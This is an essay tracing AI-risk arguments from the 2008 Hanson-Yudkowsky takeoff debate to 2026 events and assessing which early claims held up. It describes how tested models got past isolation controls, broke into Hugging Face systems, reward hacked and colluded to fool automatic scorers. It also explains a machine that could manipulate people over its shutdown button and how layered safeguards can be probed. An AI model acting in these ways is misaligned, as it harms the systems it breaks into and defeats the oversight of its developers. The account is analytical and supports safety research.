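Robin Hanson doubted that any one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very fast takeoff.

Hanson, an economist, compared AI with farming and industry, which had each made the world economy grow much faster. No single village or factory took over the world as a result, because others copied the new methods and traded with those who had them. He expected AI projects to depend on one another in the same way, since a useful mind would need many tools and pieces of knowledge, and no single group would produce most of them.

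Yudkowsky thought an AI could do without most of this exchange. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a well-designed mind would do more than a human while using less data and computation. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and a huge store of electronic data would be enough later.

Copying matters because it can keep a fast-growing project from overtaking the rest of the world. Suppose a project begins with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles its own every month, while the rest of the world hardly grows. Twenty doublings multiply its capacity by about a million, so it matches the rest of the world in less than two years. But if everyone else learns the method after six months and then grows just as fast, the project has grown only 64-fold by then, and the rest of the world remains more than 15,000 times as large.

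On these figures, a project that could keep its method secret for two years would win. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* told Hanson that this much secrecy "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Another objected that an intelligence able to improve itself would not necessarily produce a cascade of improvements. Secrecy would not help a project that needed other people's discoveries to keep doubling, and neither man could show in 2008 how much an AI would need those discoveries.

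Hanson's view makes the problem less urgent, because less would depend on solving it before the first powerful AI existed. If many AIs develop together, laws and competition may restrain them, and people can learn from early failures before any machine becomes too powerful. Such a world could still turn out badly, as Bostrom had warned in his account of competing uploads.

### Why friendliness could not be added at the end

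Even a slow takeoff would leave a problem if researchers chose their methods without considering safety. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could wait until Friendly AI was needed, then invent it and add it to a finished design. In 2001 he had used the Y2K bug as a comparison when discussing a single feature, uncertain goals. He now applied the comparison to whole methods of building AI.

Researchers had spent decades improving neural networks, but users could not see how a network reached its decisions. Evolutionary programming usually produced code that did what the programmer wanted under test conditions, but the code might also do something else. Yudkowsky's plan required an AI that would rewrite itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal, and he thought neither method could produce one. His nightmare was that the field would end up with powerful, publicly available methods that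 could produce an AI but not a Friendly one, so anyone who wanted a Friendly one would have to redo thirty years of work.

Yudkowsky's best reason for starting long before AI exists is that the choice of methods may already be fixed by the time the danger is obvious. In the field's leading textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later passed on his advice to design friendliness in from the start, as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* notes. But the advice is hard to follow if nobody knows which methods will succeed. Yudkowsky could say what was wrong with neural networks, but he had no transparent method that worked as well. If the opaque methods succeeded anyway, some of the research meant for a transparent AI would be wasted.

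Yudkowsky also considered leaving the problem to people whose intelligence had been raised by technology. Leitl had wanted uploads to come before AI for a related reason. Yudkowsky answered that scanning a brain, running it on a computer and safely improving it would take more computing power, and probably more knowledge of how minds work, than building an AI. He compared the plan to making a large airliner by enlarging a bird. He did not claim to be certain, and said he might change jobs if somebody found an easier and safer way to enhance people. But he argued that deliberately waiting would help only if enhancement came first, and could be fatal if AI did.

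### Whether anyone could do useful work yet

Yudkowsky took the "too early" objection most seriously when it came from people who agreed that the problem was important. They thought researchers understood too little to work on it, and would "just fail, or produce anti-science instead of science". Yudkowsky used "anti-science" to mean a mess of false solutions, which would be worse than simple failure because false solutions can attract students and money and persuade people that the problem is under control.

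Yudkowsky wrote that this objection was "worth worrying about." His first answer was that most of the necessary knowledge probably existed already, scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and other fields. No university course brought these subjects together, so hardly anyone knew enough of all of them. He thought anyone who said that science was not ready should first explain how long they had studied the question, since there is far more science than one person can learn.

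His second answer was that if the world was going to need experts on Friendly AI, they would have to begin studying full-time years before the need became urgent. He cited research suggesting that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Even Mozart, who began composing at four, took another thirteen years to write outstanding symphonies.

Yudkowsky agreed that it was too early to spend a very large sum on the problem. He predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for research on Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant. They would not be interested in the problem, since they had shown no curiosity about it before someone offered to pay. He feared that a Manhattan Project would only raise the proportion of noise. He wanted multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who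 had become interested without being paid. These would require considerably more money than the field had, but far less than a hundred million dollars.

Finally, he pointed out that a problem does not go away just because nobody can solve it. Tenth-century peasants, for example, faced tuberculosis even though they had no way to cure it. If researchers really could make no progress on Friendly AI, he thought they should find out what was stopping them and remove it as fast as possible.

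The last answer is the best because it holds even if the critics were right about the state of knowledge. Someone who cannot yet solve a problem may still be able to state it more clearly, learn the relevant subjects and work out what information is missing. The answer about training is weaker, because Mozart had teachers and could hear whether his music was any good, whereas a student of Friendly AI in 2006 had no expert to learn from and no machine on which to test an idea. Ten years of practice without feedback can make a person more confident but no more accurate. Yudkowsky's record gave the critics some support, since by 2006 he could not name a positive proposal in his 2001 book that he still thought correct. He could reply that discovering the flaws in those proposals had been progress.

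Yudkowsky also argued that humanity could not safely put off the problem forever. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, a species must keep its average risk of extinction below about seven in ten million a year. He doubted that human institutions could ever keep the risk that low, given how close they had come to nuclear war in 1962, and concluded that people would have to become smarter or die out. This is a reason to oppose a permanent ban, but hardly any reason to oppose a pause of a few decades.

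### Legg on proof, and on finishing first

Shane Legg, then a doctoral student in machine intelligence and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, questioned the work for a different reason. In blog posts in 2006, he argued against the idea that anyone could prove a powerful AI to be friendly. If he was right, the most ambitious part of Yudkowsky's programme would fail no matter when work on it began.

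The mathematical results that seem to support this view do not rule out proofs about particular programs. One is Gödel's theorem, which Hibbard had cited. Another is that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it multiplies correctly. Yudkowsky pointed out in his chapter that engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. To check a chip with 155 million transistors, a person picks the main steps of a proof, one program fills in the details, and a much simpler program verifies every step. In a formal proof the ten-billionth step is as reliable as the tenth, and he hoped that an AI could use a similar method to check changes to itself.

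This shows that such proofs are possible in principle. But chip designers have an exact definition of multiplication to work from, and nobody had one for friendliness. A proof that an AI would always keep its goal would not make the AI safe if the goal was wrong. Yudkowsky called choosing the wrong goal "philosophical failure". His example was a programmer who builds an AI to put a favourite political system into practice, believing that the system will make people happy.

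Legg made a more practical criticism in a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He thought that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness beforehand was unlikely to be the first to build one. The reply to him there was that nobody has any reason to get to powerful AI faster without knowing that the plan leads to a good outcome.

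The reply is a good reason for a group not to build an AI it does not understand, but, as Legg pointed out, it offers no protection if another group builds one anyway. If he was right about how long each task would take, careful researchers had to slow the others down, persuade them to use the results of safety work, or find a safety method that could be developed in time. Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that slowing the others down was nearly hopeless.

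Legg did not think safety work should wait. In a 2009 post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the Singularity Institute was "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that". He wanted an organisation that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital company does, and drop those that made no progress. This would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong design, but it would also fund the building of powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

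### Carrico on what the subject displaced

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, objected to the whole discussion. On his blog in 2007 he criticised what he called "superlative" talk about technology, such as talk of superintelligence, vastly extended lives and unlimited wealth. He argued that it distracted from present political disputes over who pays for new technologies, who benefits and who bears the risks.

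His charge does not depend on when AI will arrive, because even a real danger can take up too much attention. But he needed some evidence that the subject was crowding out anything important, and in 2007 it received very little money or attention. A person can also hold both concerns. Hibbard, for example, believed that superintelligent machines were coming and had spent years asking who would own them and how elected governments could control them.

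The charge fits Yudkowsky's strategy better than the subject as a whole. He wanted one capable group to build the first AI correctly, which left most citizens with nothing to do. In the 2006 draft he advised readers not to bother with political campaigns unless they were willing to give their whole lives to them, and warned that one life would not be enough. He later softened his position on limiting the use of supercomputers for AI research. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's book he still called such limits "a proposal of dubious benefit", but wrote that if a proposal ever got far enough to pass, he would make no significant effort to fight it, because he did not expect "the good guys" to need the largest computers.

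## 2009 to 2026: the early claims set against the systems that were built

Shane Legg had expected the first powerful AI to arrive before anyone solved friendliness, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a London company whose aim was to build one. In January 2011 Demis Hassabis, another founder, spoke at an Oxford conference hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Nick Bostrom had founded at the university in 2005. The participants had an early draft of a book by Bostrom. Anders Sandberg, who had questioned Leitl's account of underused hardware in 2001, worked at the institute and later wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recounts that its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, an old transhumanist interest, but that by about 2010 its members thought AI would matter more. Bostrom had begun a book on existential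 risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Burden et al. think the publicity may have helped bring researchers and money into the field. Politicians took notice after two public statements in 2023. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety asked world leaders to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The Center also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

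The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, gave up its plan to build a seed AI, though Burden et al. could not establish when. The institute's position on building AI may have been mixed from the start. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to persuade its staff to slow down and perhaps stop. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was designing for building an AI. This is an opponent's memory of events 25 years earlier, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky thinking that building AI was dangerous unless the people doing it were careful.

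MIRI (2025) says it worked mainly on technical research into building advanced AI safely from 2000 to about 2022, and has since focused on raising the alarm. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" in a post declaring that humanity was not going to solve the problem or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. The warnings may also have attracted people to the work they warned about. According to Transformer's review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, his account of what AI could do proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating".

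### Who built the systems, and how

The Institute had hoped that a small team would write a seed AI that both its programmers and the AI itself could understand. The companies that succeeded used neural networks instead. Developers choose a network's structure and a measure of success, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until it does well by that measure, so nobody writes the rules it follows. From 2012, faster hardware made much larger networks practical. The most general ones, language models, learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and developers then train them further for particular kinds of behaviour.

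Hibbard's predictions were closer to this than Yudkowsky's. He expected that machines would learn through reward and that wealthy organisations would own them, but he did not foresee how much a machine could learn by predicting text.

Yudkowsky's fears were a better guide to what happened than his plans. He now thinks the field has become what he feared in 2006, one whose successful methods cannot produce a Friendly AI. It is unclear when he accepted that neural networks would win. A critic commenting on MIRI's fundraising appeal remembered him favouring older, rule-based methods as late as 2015 or 2016, but in January 2026 added a correction there calling these recollections unreliable.

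The growth in computing also differed from what Leitl and Yudkowsky had feared. Burden et al. reproduce estimates that the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and about every 9.9 months after that. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase, while doubling every 9.9 months gives more than 4,000-fold. Chips did not improve nearly that fast, so developers must have used far more of them and run them for longer. The leading systems were therefore built in large facilities with expensive hardware rather than in someone's basement.

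Training now takes large data centres, which makes regulation more practical than it looked in 2002, when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could enforce a ban. In 2003 Hibbard proposed chips that would not work together in large numbers without an inspection certificate. MIRI's own staff now study how to monitor chips and verify what people use them for, and they have drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's objection could apply again if training comes to need much less computing power, because a treaty that covers only large data centres would miss a dangerous system that ran on a few machines.

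### Whether anyone could specify the goal

*Creating Friendly AI* described a machine whose programmers could write out its goals, explain them to it and ask it to correct them. A language model has no such list of goals to read or edit. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because researchers cannot inspect how these models reach their decisions.

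Theorists had trouble even with machines whose goals they could write down. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine with a shutdown button. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine expects to earn 10 points by doing its job safely. It gains by keeping people away from the button if shutdown is worth 0 points, and by making them press it if shutdown is worth 20.

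Setting shutdown at exactly 10 creates a new problem, though it seems to remove the other two. The machine can take a gamble that yields either 20 points or nothing, with equal chances, and force its own shutdown if it loses. This plan is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 10, or 15 points, so the machine prefers it to doing the job safely. The machine lacks what researchers call "corrigibility", a willingness to let people correct it. Yudkowsky wanted the same quality in 2001 and hoped that uncertainty about goals would supply it.

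Developers have had some success without solving this problem. They train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the models often do so. Goertzel takes this as a sign that machines can learn human values. Yudkowsky's early arguments would have led a reader to expect less from opaque methods. But developers can observe a model's behavior only under the conditions they have tried, and Molloy's plan to breed docile AIs had the same weakness.

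### Training for the wrong target

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the models' assigned tasks. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was for internal research only.

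Anyone who had followed the argument about smiley faces would have recognised the explanation. When a model solves a problem in training, the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the solution, whether or not the model's makers wanted it. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), posted by NASCUS, an association of American credit-union regulators, reports that a model that had completed a task after using an unauthorised message board became more likely to use one again. During training, the models also became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a common problem in both training and testing. The report also warns that persistence, which makes a model useful, can make the problem worse.

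An outside investigation reached a similar conclusion about the models' aims. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for METR, which tests AI systems. Many of the messages between the models were about how to pass seemingly impossible tests by tricking the automatic scorer. According to the passage quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how that scorer worked.

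This resembles the rule in Eurisko that raised its own score by recording false credit for itself. It also gives some support to the critics who thought wireheading was inevitable. Yudkowsky's answer to them worked only for an AI whose goals refer to the outside world, and training an AI on a score does not reliably produce such goals.

Yudkowsky's argument about smiley faces also required the mistake to stay hidden until the machine was too powerful to correct. That did not happen here, because OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, stopped the tests and traced the attack. But an OpenAI team had already seen models reaching the internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hibbard and Goertzel had both counted on people correcting machines while the machines were still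 weak, and this delay is a reason to doubt that people will always do so in time.

The evidence has limits. The models' task was to break into software, and a reader of the METR report noted its estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into by the intended method. Such a test encourages cheating, so it cannot show how often models cheat at ordinary work. Readers on LessWrong, where METR's report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that OpenAI had restricted the questions, could redact the text and had not let the investigators query the main model. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

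The LessWrong editors who recommended the report wrote that people had predicted such behaviour long ago in outline but not in detail. One of the details conflicts with an early claim by Yudkowsky, who had treated the possibility of an AI copying human reactions from literature as a minor exception. Such copying is now normal in models trained on human writing. The agents' written reasoning included cries of excitement and appeals to honour and gut feeling, and one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. An investigator said excitement seemed common but that nobody had studied it systematically. None of this shows that the models felt anything, but imitated human reactions can still affect what a model does.

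### How sudden the takeoff has been

In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers to assume that an AI would go from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours. By October 2026 no AI had done so. Language models had improved publicly over several years, and several companies had stayed fairly close to one another, roughly as Goertzel and Hanson had expected. In 2008 Hanson imagined a company whose tools improved one another until it could enter and dominate most industries. Yudkowsky replied that this would require something as important as the invention of animal or human brains. By October 2026 no AI company had achieved such dominance.

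Yudkowsky's argument, though, was about an AI that could do AI research, and companies have only recently had one that does much of it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

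The share of research work that machines do also differs from the resulting gain in speed. Suppose machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The research would take 74 per cent of the original time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. If machines did 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. If machines took over the work at a steady rate, research could therefore speed up only a little for some time, then enormously near the end.

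This simple model leaves out experiments that take a fixed time and the need for people to check the results, either of which could prevent the final surge. Under the model, a sudden takeoff could still follow the gradual progress so far, so the people who debated the question in 2008 have had no need to change sides. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira describes a two-hour debate that continued the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Shapira, whose position is close to Yudkowsky's, put the chance of disaster at about 50 per cent, and Hanson put it below 1 per cent.

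### The dates

The early timeline forecasts did badly, especially the short-range ones. Shariatmadari (2025) writes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

| Source | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology destroys humanity by 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology in 2015 and AI beyond the human level in 2020 | Wrong |
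| Singularity Institute, 2001 | True AI within ten years | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines reach human intelligence by 2029 | Open |
| Hibbard, 2001 | Intelligent machines within about a hundred years | Open |

Kurzweil's date looks much less strange than it did in 2005. Goertzel still accepts a similar date, although he thinks human-level AI will need other methods besides larger language models. If the date proves right, that will be only modest evidence for Kurzweil's reasoning, because so many people made forecasts that one of them was likely to come close.

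Shariatmadari fairly points out in Yudkowsky's defence that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom and still be right. A wrong prediction of when a machine would arrive does not refute an argument about what it would do once it arrived, but it matters to anyone deciding how much to trust the same person's confidence now.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

That confidence had grown by September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They say they are not exaggerating. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI told its donors that several members of Congress had found it valuable, but that it was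 not yet clear whether they would act.

The central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines two old ideas. One is that people who build a machine without being able to see or choose its goals will probably not get the goals they want. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which Bostrom later named the "orthogonality thesis" and Yudkowsky had denied as a teenager. Aaronson, a computer scientist, called this thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of the case and wrote that he would debate it with Soares.

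Goertzel, once the Institute's head of research, accepts that nobody can rule out extinction, but he objects to the step from "it might happen" to "it almost certainly will". He agrees that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but he argues that people will instead build machines from human materials and begin by having them serve human beings. He also thinks that intelligence and kindness tend to develop together, and points out that mammals are cleverer and more caring than reptiles.

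The point about random minds is good, and it means we can infer little from the number of possible unfriendly minds alone. The comparison with mammals is weaker. Mammals raise their young, and natural selection favored care for offspring for reasons unrelated to intelligence in general. A machine would need some equivalent, and training by reward does not obviously provide one. A commenter on Goertzel's essay added that, contrary to Goertzel's claim, the book does not call beneficial AI impossible, since its thesis is limited to current techniques. Goertzel's own system is unlike a language model, so that part of the thesis might not apply to it, though Yudkowsky and Soares would still ask whether he understood the system well enough.

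Other critics attacked the quality of the argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more up to date than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they did not fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained of a lack of evidence. They have an interest in the answer, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world. Their title still points to a real difficulty, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom recognised this in 2002 when he argued that trial and error would not work. But some of the premises lead to testable predictions about weaker machines, such as how often training produces behaviour its makers did not intend.

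Not all veterans of the mailing lists agreed with Yudkowsky. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, recalled being on a list with him and Goertzel in the late 1990s, and agreed with nearly all of Goertzel's review. A transhumanist reviewer took the opposite view from Yudkowsky in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025). Even some people worried about AI thought his stark message unwise. Astral Codex Ten's review describes a split between incrementalists, who hope a moderate tone will keep academia, industry and government listening, and MIRI, which thinks the public is ready for a plain warning.

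### The old arguments about timing

On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky met Max More, Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More online to discuss these questions. Two accounts of their positions come from people with a side in the argument. Vita-More (2025), in *AI and Human Change*, invited people to the event and presented the speakers as four old friends who disagreed. She wrote that the public debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration", and promised better questions rather than consensus. The other account, an article in Mindplex, is by a self-described hardline supporter of AI who missed the live event and watched the edited recording.

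More's position had changed least. In Vita-More's summary, he stood for the "proactionary principle", which favours progress guided by informed risk-taking. He told the others that everyone alive was dying of old age and that AI might save them. He had made the same argument against Joy in 2000, and Bostrom's recent work on timing starts from it.

Yudkowsky had almost swapped positions with his old opponents. He called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. If going ahead with AI means almost certain death, then by his own arithmetic of 2001, a ban with only a small chance of working is worth trying.

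His critics now make the argument he once made against bans. Goertzel warns that fear will drive development underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous people, or give control of it to a small elite. Secret development is a real danger, but data centres are easier to find than the basement projects of 2001. Goertzel's worry about an elite is harder to answer, because a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt could misuse its power.

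Some of the speakers proposed several imperfect safeguards instead of one perfect one, an approach known as the Swiss cheese model because the holes in one slice need not line up with those in the next. If each of four safeguards stops 90 per cent of failures, and the failures are independent, one failure in 10,000 gets through. This protects well against accidents, but less reliably against a machine that searches for the holes, or when one weakness defeats several safeguards together. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack, writing that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

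The group also discussed whether people should improve their own brains or merge with AI, as More had suggested in 2000 and Yudkowsky still doubted. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have invented the paperclip example. Vita-More observed that the four were good people who had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned". The writer in Mindplex took this as a reason to accept some disagreement between people and machines. The comparison leaves out power, since none of the four could have overruled everyone else.

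### Calls to slow down

Later in 2026, people inside the industry began to ask for something closer to Leitl's delay than to either extreme. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

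Outside evaluators can report a danger, but their findings slow nothing down unless somebody acts on them. The other two steps need rivals to cooperate, which raises Yudkowsky's old objection that careful groups slow down first. A company made the first actual pauses in response to its own failures. The Associated Press reported that by 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. The company said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

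*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one we get. Both departed from the 2001 assumption that there would be no warning.

### Religion, ideology or research

Scholars have explained the movement in several ways, and some of the explanations are meant as criticism. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, calls one strand "Apocalyptic AI". As Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, set it out, this strand has four features that it shares with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world:

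- It divides the world in two, with mind and machine on one side and body and biology on the other.
- Its believers feel alienated, because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
- It promises a glorious new world, made of computation.
- People will enter that world in a transformed state, as uploads.

Geraci based his description on books by Moravec and Kurzweil, and it fits them. It also fits the young Yudkowsky of 1996 quite well. It fits the later Yudkowsky less well, because he thought the outcome depended on engineering and could easily kill everyone. A resemblance to religion may explain why people found an idea attractive, but it doesn't determine whether the idea is true. Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

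Other critics treat the movement as an ideology. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism, Extropianism and the belief in a coming Singularity with four later or related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace their historical roots. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* similarly criticizes the 2025 book. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares still want a superintelligence and a posthuman future, and object only to building one before anyone is ready.

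The history supports part of this, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk included permanent failure to become posthuman. But a shared ideology cannot explain why More, Goertzel and Yudkowsky, who all came out of the same movement, disagree sharply about whether to build the machine now. And if the warning is correct, a person who wants no posthuman future has even more reason to worry. Some transhumanists reject outsiders' descriptions of them. In September 2025, More replied to two critics in *Extropic Thoughts* with "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism".

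Bareis and his colleagues examined the academic literature instead of the movement's ideals. They searched two databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to who owns the technology or how people use it. Some authors defined dangerous AI as conscious, and one expected it to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

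The criticisms of those papers are fair, but Yudkowsky had already attacked the same mistake in 2001. The method could not properly test Yudkowsky's own work because it excluded most of the books, blogs and institute reports in which the argument developed. The search also predated the incidents of 2026. The complaint about ownership applies more strongly to the early Friendly AI programme, and Hibbard had made it in 2003.

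### What later researchers used

Burden et al. give a third explanation, in which the speculation of the early 2000s became a research field. They describe mostly theoretical work in the 2000s and early 2010s, followed by experiments on real systems once neural networks showed what advanced AI might look like. Several early ideas remained in use, including Yudkowsky's convergent subgoals, which reappeared as the "drives" that Stephen Omohundro expected in goal-seeking machines and which Bostrom developed as "instrumental convergence".

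The theory still assumed that an advanced AI would always act to maximize expected value by some fixed measure, an assumption Burden et al. question. People are intelligent without behaving like that, so an intelligent machine might not either. The shutdown problem is serious for a machine that does, but results about it do not automatically apply to a language model whose behaviour varies with the situation.

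The detailed plans fared much worse. Nobody has built the goal system described in *Creating Friendly AI*. Burden et al. treat Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and note that it never specified how much agreement among people would be enough. No developer can prove that a large neural network will keep a particular goal, which was the kind of guarantee Yudkowsky wanted.

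MIRI's later research had mixed results too. In the discussion of the 2025 appeal, a staff member gave a personal opinion that its theoretical work on agents was a "slam dunk" and that many of its ideas had become basic to later discussion. The staff member also said that an ambitious project that occupied many people in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Since an employee is likely to favor MIRI, the admission of failure is more believable than the praise.

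Researchers now have the machines that the early writers lacked, so they can study motives by looking at what training produces. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to log every such incident and, in the most serious cases, to find out what motivated the agents and which conditions in training or use produced that motivation.
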